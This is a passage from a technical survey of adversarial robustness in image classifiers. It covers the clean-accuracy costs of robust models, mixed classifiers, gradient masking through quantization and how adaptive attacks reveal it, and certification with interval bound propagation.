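| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −17.47 | −24.34 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −8.52 | −9.48 | −17.88 |

These means include many old and weak models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best ones give up. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the mean gap to the best ordinary network is 5.85 points, about half the mean gap for all 98 models. The improvement is smaller on the harder datasets, where the ten most robust models still trail by 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

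The measured loss of clean accuracy can depend as much on the reference model as on the defence. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.50%, which is 5.9 points above the record adversarially trained model, but the two also differ in network design and training data. *VanillaBench* tries to remove the effect of data by also computing references that exclude models trained on extra data. This filter doesn't seem to work well, since the best ImageNet result is 91.0% with or without it and comes from CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text.

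Comparing similar designs has the opposite weakness, because it probably understates the loss. No one has published the accuracy of the largest robust designs after ordinary training, so Bunzel substitutes a smaller related design for 94 of the models. For WideResNet-70-16 the substitute is WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The record model scores only 1.7 points below that. However, the substitute is smaller and was trained only on the standard images, while Bartoldson's record network, which has the same design as Amini's, was also trained on 300 million generated ones. The fairest reference would be an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same images, which would probably score above 95.34%.

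The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.47 points looks too large because *VanillaBench* almost certainly compares the most robust CIFAR-100 model with an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10. That model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* puts it 20.21 points below an ordinary network of similar design. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly what the substitute gets on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean gap for the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match is 13.96 points, which is a safer figure.

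### What the newer training methods gain

Many methods aim to improve clean and robust accuracy together, and two from 2026 show the typical gains. Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), from Wang and Ye's group, is based on an experiment with images near the decision boundary. The network classifies these images correctly, but an attack a tenth of the usual size can change its prediction. Weakening the training attack on them barely changed robustness, and a suitably weakened attack improved clean accuracy, so RAAT uses smaller perturbations for these images. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies matches a blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

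In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module, A3, that rescales the network's internal signals. The module can strengthen or weaken the signals that an attack exploits. During training, the network uses the strengthened version as an example of what to avoid. After training, it makes predictions with only the weakened version. The table compares both methods with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, in percent.

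| Method | Network | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 |
| A3 | ResNet-18 | 85.04 → 84.37 | 44.28 → 47.28 |
| A3 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.57 → 86.64 | 48.18 → 51.62 |

RAAT gains about a point of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, it beats Cons-AT, an earlier method that also trains for consistent predictions, by only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of robust accuracy, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. A3 gains more robust accuracy but usually loses some clean accuracy, so part of its gain comes from giving up clean accuracy and part from a better trade-off between the two.

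A3 also shows why the choice of attack matters. On the ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3.0 points. Most of the gain under PGD therefore came from making PGD less effective, as gradient masking would.

The two groups' baselines differ by about 2 points in clean accuracy and 2.5 in robust accuracy, although both used PGD training on a ResNet-18. A gain measured against another group's baseline could easily come from such differences in set-up. Both methods end more than 20 points below the record for robust accuracy. Neither group tested its method with hundreds of millions of generated images, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold at that scale.

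### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A different way to recover clean accuracy is to combine two existing networks. In *VanillaBench*, the models closest to the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all have clean accuracies that match those of mixed classifiers. Bai's group developed one of these, MixedNUTS, which needs no further training of either network. It averages their class probabilities:

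(1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

The robust network's weight α (unrelated to the PGD step size) is at least one half. The ordinary network puts all its probability on one class, so its contribution always has the same strength, while the robust network's contribution depends on its confidence. If the robust network's top class leads the runner-up by at least (1 − α)/α, the ordinary network can't change the combined prediction.

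This helps because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on a clean image. Suppose α is 0.6, so the necessary lead is 0.67. On a clean picture of a dog, the robust network wrongly gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, while the ordinary network gives "dog" 1. The mixture gives "dog" 0.64 and "cat" 0.27, correcting the mistake. On an attacked picture, the robust network gives "dog" 0.85 and "cat" 0.05, but the attack makes the ordinary network give "cat" 1. The mixture gives "dog" 0.51 and "cat" 0.43, so its answer is still correct.

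MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's scores so that narrow leads shrink and clear leads grow. The transformation has only three parameters, which are tuned together with α on a small set of images. The tuning corrects as many mistakes on clean images as possible while keeping about 98.5% or 99% of the robust network's correct answers under attack. The results, in percent, use AutoAttack at 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

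| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Mixed, clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Mixed, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 | 93.27 | 95.19 | 71.07 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 75.22 | 83.08 | 42.67 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 | 78.92 | 81.48 | 59.56 | 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100, mixing closes about half the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks and lowers robust accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it closes a little over a third of the gap. Part of the gain comes from the large additional image collections used to train the ordinary networks.

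A standard attack could overestimate the robustness of such a mixture, because the ordinary network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient and the transformation can also flatten the robust network's gradient. Bai and colleagues gave AutoAttack's gradient-based parts a smooth substitute for the mixture and tested the resulting images on the real one. When they left the transformation fully in the substitute, CIFAR-100 accuracy appeared to be 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded on 12 images where the other attacks had failed. When they let the gradient partly bypass the transformation, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack succeeded on no additional images. This makes serious gradient masking unlikely, although a stronger attack could still lower the figure.

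The mixture has to run both networks on every image. Compared with the robust network alone, this takes about 25% more computation on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet.

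## Does gradient quantization stop PGD?

Gradient quantization often makes ordinary PGD fail, mostly because PGD can no longer find the adversarial examples that still exist. When attackers account for the rounding, most of the apparent robustness disappears, and what remains usually comes from adversarial training.

Researchers use "gradient quantization" to mean several things. In this comparison, it means rounding a network's inputs, activations (the outputs of its internal units) or weights so that the gradient available to an attacker is zero or misleading. In distributed training, it usually means rounding the gradients that computers send each other, which saves bandwidth and can help protect the privacy of the training data. This rounding ends with training, so an attacker can still compute exact gradients from the finished network. Attacks use quantization too. PGD rounds gradients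 very coarsely, keeping only the sign of each entry, and Liu and Tsang proposed quantized gradients in 2020 as a way to strengthen attacks.

Nobody seems to have published a PGD test of a defence that rounds the gradient itself. A white-box attacker computes the gradient from the weights, so the defender cannot round it. The defender can only change the network so that its gradient is of little use to the attacker.

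### How rounding hides the gradient

The graph of a rounding function looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere with jumps at the thresholds between rounded values. The gradient that PGD needs is a product of the slopes of all the operations between the input and the loss, so if the network rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

Suppose the two-input classifier from the earlier examples, with the score f = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, first rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.25. For the same input (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, both values stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and round to 0.5, so the score is 0.20 everywhere in the box. Without rounding, PGD lowered it to −0.10. Rounding therefore removes every adversarial example in the box.

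With ε = 0.15, the attacker can reach (0.35, 0.65), which rounds to (0.25, 0.75) and gives a score of −0.55. Without rounding, the score there would be −0.25. Rounding makes the worst case worse because it turns a change of 0.15 into one of 0.25. But PGD never moves if it starts at the original input, so the classifier would appear robust in a PGD test.

The good result at ε = 0.1 also depends on the input being 0.5, which is as far as possible from the thresholds at 0.375 and 0.625. An input of 0.36 would cross a threshold after a change of just over 0.015. If input values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 80% of them would be within 0.1 of a threshold, and 25% would be within 8/255. At that rate, an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 could still push about 770 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values across a threshold.

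MNIST is an exception because most of its pixels are pure black or white. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, cite a finding that on average only 6% of an image's pixels are between 0.2 and 0.8. If the network rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can change the rounded value of only those pixels. In the cited experiment, a normally trained network with rounded inputs had an error rate of 11.4% under an iterated version of FGSM. Rounding can therefore give real protection when the data are already close to the rounded values, which is rarely true of photographs.

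### How attackers get around rounding

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the standard attack on such defences, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the network's output and loss with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if the rounding were a similar function with a useful slope. The simplest choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This is reasonable because a rounded value is close to the original, so over many rounding steps the two rise at the same average rate.

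In the two-input example, the attacker uses the identity to recover the gradient of the unrounded classifier. The table shows the attack with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.04.

| Step | Point after projection | Rounded point | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
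| 4 | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.25, 0.75) | −0.55 |

The score doesn't change for the first three steps, but the attack keeps moving in the right direction, and at the fourth step both inputs cross a threshold.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and other adaptive attacks on nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all with claimed but unproven white-box robustness. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

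### Thermometer encoding

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, from Buckman and colleagues. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged. PGD can't follow a gradient through the encoding, so Buckman's group wrote a new attack for these inputs. Under that attack, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the encoding gave 50% accuracy alone and 80% with adversarial training.

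Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone and from 80% to 30% for the adversarially trained network. In the same study, Mądry's adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47% accuracy. Thermometer encoding therefore seems to have made adversarial training less effective, probably because the network trained on examples from the weaker attack and never learned to resist the stronger one.

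The encoding did not reduce clean accuracy. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) list 89.88% for the adversarially trained version in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's network. Without the re-test, the encoding would have looked better than plain adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy.

### Quantized activations

Rakin and colleagues proposed rounding the activations inside the network instead of the input. Their method passes each activation through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, then rounds the rescaled result to one of a few levels. With two bits, the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A second version learns the rounding thresholds during adversarial training.

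With learned two-bit thresholds, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 85.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.83% accuracy under seven-step PGD at ε = 0.031. With ordinary activations and the same training, it had 87.59% clean accuracy and 48.70% under PGD. Gaining 31 points under PGD while losing less than 2 points of clean accuracy would be extraordinary. Even networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images have not reached 79.83% under AutoAttack at this radius.

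Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, repeated the experiment with two-bit activations. They attacked each network directly with PGD, and with images that PGD generated on a separate adversarially trained network of a different design (VGG-16). They also tried replacing tanh with ReLU6, which is linear between 0 and 6 and flat outside that range. All three networks in the table are adversarially trained, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

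| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
| Two-bit, tanh | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
| Two-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

A transferred attack uses no information about the target's gradient, so it should be weaker than a white-box one. It is weaker on the full-precision and ReLU6 networks, by 15.1 and 10.5 points. On the tanh network, it is stronger by 9.5 points, so white-box PGD must be failing to find some adversarial examples. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table and its caption agree.) The tanh network's true robust accuracy is at most 61.57%, and probably far lower, given how much weaker the transferred attack was than white-box PGD on the other two networks.

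With ReLU6, the sign of masking disappears. The rounded network is 1.6 points less robust than the full-precision one, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the masking to tanh, whose slope approaches zero when its input is far from zero.

### A smooth staircase

Zheng and colleagues tried to keep the gradient finite with a method they call soft quantization. The network's first layer applies a staircase function with steep but smooth rises instead of jumps. They trained the network on clean images with added random noise, without using adversarial examples.

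In practice, the rises were so steep that the function was barely smooth. For CIFAR-10, the staircase had two rises, each with a slope of about 3,200 at its middle. At 1/255 from the middle, the formula gives a slope of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. PGD would get a useful gradient only at pixels whose values lay almost exactly on a rise.

Their theoretical argument is that a small PGD step raises the loss by roughly the step size times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, so a network whose gradients are small everywhere should be safe. They also argue that PGD training has nearly the same aim. The approximation fails on a staircase because the gradient at a point does not reflect nearby jumps. In the two-input example, the true gradient is zero at every point in the table, but the score still falls by 0.75 at the last step.

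On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the soft-quantization network had 78.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 34.43% under an attack adapted to the quantization. An adversarially trained network had 46.62%. On ImageNet at 4/255, soft quantization lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 73.4%. Its accuracy was 32.6% under PGD and 22.6% under the adapted attack. The undefended network had 6.0% under PGD, so this defence makes the attack harder. Training on CIFAR-10 took nine hours instead of more than three days.

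In Zheng and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, soft quantization was 12 points less robust than PGD training, which is poor support for their conclusion that PGD training is probably unnecessary. Even soft quantization's 34.43% robust accuracy may be too high, because the adapted attack, as they describe it, removed the staircase completely while making the adversarial images and put it back only to test them. Athalye and colleagues kept the defence in place when computing the loss and replaced it only when computing the gradient. They found that replacing it for both made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

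### Binary networks

A binary network uses only the weights +1 and −1, which saves memory and computation. Some also restrict the activations to two values. These networks can look robust even without adversarial training. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) attacked them on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255 in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column shows the results of their improved attack.

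| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Improved PGD, 1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

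Rounding the weights does not make the loss a step function of the input, so the gradient must vanish for another reason. One cause is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's scores are large. This problem led AutoAttack's designers to replace that loss.

The improved attack uses temperature scaling, which multiplies all the scores by a positive constant before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change the network's predictions. In the AutoAttack example, scores of 200, 40 and 20 gave a gradient of exactly zero. Multiplying them by 0.029 gives 5.8, 1.16 and 0.58, and the correct class's probability falls to about 98.5%. The gradient is then no longer zero, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

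The constant can't be too small either, because it also shrinks the gradient of the scores. Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose it. The first sets the constant to the inverse of the average factor by which the network stretches small changes to its input, then lowers the constant further if the correct class's probability is still within 0.01 of 1. The second searches for the constant that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input. With either method, the attack reduced the accuracy of every normally trained binary network tested on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5%.

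Adversarially trained networks kept much more of their accuracy. Three ResNet-18s with binary weights had 41.3% to 42.8% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 39.3% to 42.1% under the strongest of the improved attacks. The full-precision network had 48.7% and 47.2%, respectively. The robustness of these networks was therefore mostly real, but binary weights reduced it by 5 to 8 points.

### Does rounding add any real robustness?

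Lin and colleagues compared a network's first-layer activations on clean and attacked images, before and after rounding them to three bits. For small attacks, rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together. Once ε exceeded about 3/255, rounding pushed them further apart because more values crossed a rounding threshold. The problem is worse in later layers, since an ordinary network amplifies the attacker's change from layer to layer.

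Their method, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep that change small enough for rounding to remove. It limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant for a chain of layers is at most the product of the constants for each one. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of 58, while ten layers with a constant of 1 couldn't stretch them at all. Training therefore adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to

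Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the layers. If WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W preserves distances exactly.

The table shows the effect on a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Training | Full precision | 4-bit activations | 1-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
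| Ordinary | 94.8 / 39.3 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 42.0 / 9.0 |
| With the penalty | 95.9 / 49.1 | 95.8 / 49.8 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

Rounding to four bits halves the accuracy under attack when used without the penalty. Rounding helps a little once the penalty is added, but the penalty accounts for most of the improvement and also improves clean accuracy slightly.

FGSM is a weak attack, and the method did worse against PGD. The one-bit network with the penalty had only 4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. Adding the method to PGD training raised robust accuracy from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Lin and colleagues combined it with training on a one-step attack from a random start. Accuracy under PGD rose from 30% to 47%, and clean accuracy stayed at 96.6%.

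These gains are more credible than the earlier claims because the attack treated the rounding as the identity when computing gradients. However, the attack took only ten steps at 8/255. The study also didn't include a PGD-trained network with the penalty but without rounding, so the whole gain could come from the penalty. The results for transferred attacks are mixed, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Transferred PGD images at 8/255 lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 83% without the method and 86% with it. They lowered the accuracy of normally trained networks to 64% without the method and 50% with it.

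Sridhar and colleagues isolated the effect of rounding more clearly. They took networks that were already adversarially trained and rounded the activations after one block of layers down to multiples of one eighth. A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had 48.77% accuracy under PGD at the same radius. With rounding, its accuracy under BPDA was between 48.74% and 49.58%, depending on the block. The wide ResNet improved from 53.72% to 54.13% at best. Gains of less than a point could easily be noise. A ResNet-18 without adversarial training stayed at 0% wherever they put the rounding.

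The ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 84.63% before rounding. Rounding after the first layer lowered its accuracy under a weak attack of 2/255 from 76.69% to 75.25%, so it probably lowers clean accuracy a little as well.

In the same experiments, rounding helped much less when the attacker accounted for it. A ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 had 19.37% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With rounding after its first layer, accuracy was 24.48% when the attacker made the images on the unrounded network, but 20.78% when the attacker kept the rounding in place to compute the loss. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the weaker attack. Soft quantization's 34.43% may be too high for the same reason.

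### A 2026 defence

Newer defences are often tested against adapted attacks from the start, but these attacks can still miss masking. *QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to protect networks that recognise a person's actions from how their joints move. The method rounds the joint coordinates to multiples of 0.1. Inside the network, it replaces many feature vectors (lists of internal values) with the closest match from a learned set and rounds some other values.

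Chen and colleagues treated the rounding as the identity when computing gradients. They ran 300 steps of PGD with ε = 0.01, and 100 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD variant with the DLR loss and ε = 0.005. The table shows results for one base network on 56,578 recordings of 60 actions. Attack success is the percentage of correctly classified recordings that the attack caused the network to misclassify, so lower is better for the defender.

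| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD success, ε = 0.01 | DLR attack success, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 99.98 | 99.42 |
| Input rounding only | 70.64 | 84.46 | 59.93 |
| Feature rounding only | 72.95 | 5.94 | 100 |
| Both | 71.02 | 5.99 | 54.86 |

Any change within 0.005 is also within 0.01, so the full defence must have adversarial examples within 0.01 for at least 54.86% of these recordings. PGD found them for only 5.99%. With feature rounding alone, PGD failed on 94% of the recordings, even though all of them had an adversarial example at half the radius. The pattern held for all three base networks and all three datasets. Against the full defence, PGD succeeded on 1.3% to 12.9% of recordings and the DLR attack on 31% to 67%.

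Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence absorbs small changes as well as obscuring the gradient. Their results contradict this for feature rounding alone, which let a gradient-free attack succeed with smaller joint movements than it needed against the undefended network. The evidence for input rounding is better, since the attack had to move the joints about four times as far on average when the network rounded its inputs. It is also plausible that input rounding removes many small attacks, because only a tenth of the coordinates would be within 0.005 of a threshold if they were spread evenly.

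Coarser input rounding also slightly reduces clean accuracy. With the full defence, increasing the rounding step from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the DLR attack's success rate from 89.09% to 54.86% and clean accuracy from 71.86% to 71.02%. On the most accurate of the three base networks, the full defence lowered clean accuracy from 80.9% to 77.47%.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list four signs of gradient masking, and every masked defence they knew of showed at least one.

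| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats PGD | PGD can take many steps and correct its course | Rakin and colleagues' two-bit network had 76.37% accuracy under FGSM and 79.83% under PGD |
| An attack without the target's gradient beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has more information | Transferred images lowered adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack left 80% |
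| An attack with no limit on the change fails | The attacker could replace the whole picture | The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, never succeeded against Rakin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks in the time allowed |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing | In the two-input example at ε = 0.15, about 15% of random points in the box are adversarial, but PGD from the original input finds none |

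Rakin and colleagues interpreted some of these signs as evidence of robustness. They reported that ZOO, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, never succeeded. ZOO estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. On a staircase the output usually doesn't change, so ZOO fails for the same reason as PGD. Rakin and colleagues also found that adversarial images transferred from a VGG-16 lowered the two-bit network's accuracy to 60.46%, well below its 79.83% under white-box PGD. They don't state the radius of the transferred attack, so this comparison is less certain than the one Lin's group made later.

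Transferred images also reveal the gradient masking that FGSM training can cause. Lin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, and its accuracy was 94.18% against white-box FGSM but only 51.65% on FGSM images generated from another network.

A masked defence can pass some of these tests. When Gupta and Ajanthan increased the radius of their attack on a binary network, its accuracy fell as it should, and they suspect the random start before PGD caused this. Transferred images and extra PGD steps did reveal the masking. Even passing every test does not prove robustness, because an attacker needs only one method that works, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

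## How does interval bound propagation prove that no attack can succeed?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper bound on every activation in the network, given that the attacker can change each input value by at most ε. If these bounds show that the correct class always has the highest score, no change within that limit can cause a misclassification. The proof covers every attack that stays within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't use gradients, so an uninformative gradient can't produce a false proof.

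IBP's bounds are often much wider than the true range of the outputs, so it can fail to certify a robust network. It works mainly on networks whose training has kept the bounds narrow. According to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), Mirman and colleagues were the first to train a certifiably robust network on interval bounds, in 2018, and Gowal's group then made the method more effective.

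### Passing the box through the layers

Most image classifiers alternate between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. An activation function then changes each resulting number separately. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

IBP starts with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each input value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. An affine layer changes them to

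μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. An output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Each input therefore adds its half-width times the size of its weight, whatever the sign.

Activation functions are even simpler. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its lowest and highest outputs come from the lowest and highest inputs. IBP therefore applies the function to both ends of the interval, and the same rule works for any function that never decreases. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

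For the two-input classifier from the earlier examples, this is the same calculation we did by hand to prove it safe at ε = 0.05. IBP extends it to networks with many layers.

IBP also gives the right answer for the version that rounds its inputs, where PGD failed. The rounded value never decreases as the input rises, so IBP rounds both ends of the interval. With ε = 0.15, this gives a lowest possible score of −0.55, which is the score of the adversarial example that PGD missed.

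*CTBENCH* gives a small example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | −2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 2 |

The minus sign in the last step swaps the ends of the interval. The result proves that y is never negative. The bounds are also exact, since the inputs (1, 1) give 0 and (−1, −1) give 2.

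### Turning the bounds into a certificate

At the last layer, IBP has an interval for each class's logit. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the bounds are 2.1 to 3.5 for "dog", 0.4 to 1.8 for "cat" and −1.0 to 0.9 for "horse". The worst-case logits are 2.1, 1.8 and 0.9, so the picture is certifiably safe. If the upper bound for "cat" were 2.4, the method couldn't certify the picture, but that wouldn't prove that an attack exists. The scores might reach the lower bound for "dog" and the upper bound for "cat" at different points in the box, or never reach them.

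Gowal and colleagues reduce this problem by not bounding the last layer's logits separately. The difference between two logits is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer h:

(w₁ − w₂) · h + (b₁ − b₂)

Here w₁ and b₁ are the weights and constant for the correct class, and w₂ and b₂ are those for another class. IBP can bound this difference directly, with a half-width of |w₁ − w₂| · r. Bounding the logits separately gives (|w₁| + |w₂|) · r, which is never smaller and is usually larger.

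For example, if h is a single number between 1 and 3 and the two logits are 2h and h, the separate bounds are 2 to 6 and 1 to 3. These overlap, so they don't show which logit is larger. But the difference between the logits is h, which is at least 1, so the model always predicts the first class.

Skipping the last layer's separate bounds helps small networks most. Gowal and colleagues trained each design ten times on MNIST with ε = 0.4 and compared the median accuracy that IBP could certify. With a cross-entropy loss, skipping these bounds raised the median from 74.33% to 75.06% for the small network, but only from 83.61% to 83.67% for the large one. With a different loss from earlier work, the small network gained 3.9 points.

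Measuring certified accuracy requires the correct labels. For a new, unlabelled image, the same calculation can prove only that the network's prediction doesn't change within the box, and that prediction could be wrong.

### Why the bounds can be too wide

IBP keeps a separate interval for each number the network computes and no information about how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose a network copies one input x into two hidden units and subtracts the second from the first. The output is always 0. But if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP gives both hidden units that interval, which allows one to be 0.4 while the other is 0.6. It therefore bounds the output between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

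If a classifier added 0.1 to this output and used the sign as its prediction, its score would always be 0.1, so no attack could change the prediction. But IBP would give the score a lower bound of −0.1, so it couldn't certify the prediction.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains this loss for networks without activation functions. With two layers, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁| r, while IBP gives |W₂| |W₁| r. Multiplying the matrices before removing the minus signs lets positive and negative contributions cancel, but IBP removes the signs first, so nothing can cancel. In the copying network, the two paths from the input to the output have weights of 1 and −1. These add up to 0 in the true calculation, but IBP treats both as 1 and gets 2, which it multiplies by the input half-width of 0.1 to get 0.2.

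Mao and Müller's group measure the problem with a ratio they call tightness, which is the true width divided by the IBP width. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when its bounds are almost useless. For a two-layer network with random starting weights and 500 hidden units, the ratio of the average widths is about 0.056, so IBP's interval is about 18 times too wide. The error multiplies with depth, and by their formula, six such layers would make the interval more than 5,000 times too wide. Scaling all the weights down wouldn't help, because it shrinks both widths by the same factor.

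### Training on the worst-case logits

IBP becomes a defence when training uses its bounds. Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's logit falls or another logit rises, so the loss at the worst-case logits is at least as high as the loss at any point in the box. IBP training therefore reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, unlike adversarial training, which reduces a lower bound.

Gowal and colleagues combine this with the ordinary loss:

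κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case logits)

For the two-input classifier with ε = 0.1, the clean score is 0.20 and the lowest score is −0.10. Their losses are 0.60 and 0.74, so with κ = ½ the combined loss is 0.67. In this single-layer case, the IBP loss equals the loss under the worst attack. In a deeper network it is usually higher, because the bounds also include outputs that no input can produce.

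Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ and raises ε to its full value. Gowal and colleagues tried final values of ½ and 0 for κ and kept whichever worked better. Their schedules, in training steps, were as follows.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradual change | Total steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 100 |
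| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The final training ε can be larger than the test ε. On CIFAR-10, Gowal's group made it 10% larger, so they trained networks at 8.8/255 for testing at 8/255.

Raising ε slowly was essential. In a test on MNIST with a target ε of 0.4, no network trained without the ε schedule exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so these networks had probably learned to classify every image as a one.

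Shi and colleagues explain the failure by how quickly the intervals grow in an untrained network. On average, each layer multiplies their width by

(n / 2) · E|W|

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and E|W| is the average size of a weight. The factor of one half comes from ReLU, which cuts off the negative part of each interval. With a standard way of choosing the starting weights, this equals √n / 4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. A few such layers make the worst-case logits enormous and the loss useless for training. Starting at ε = 0 avoids this because the intervals have no width, and the weights can adjust as the box grows.

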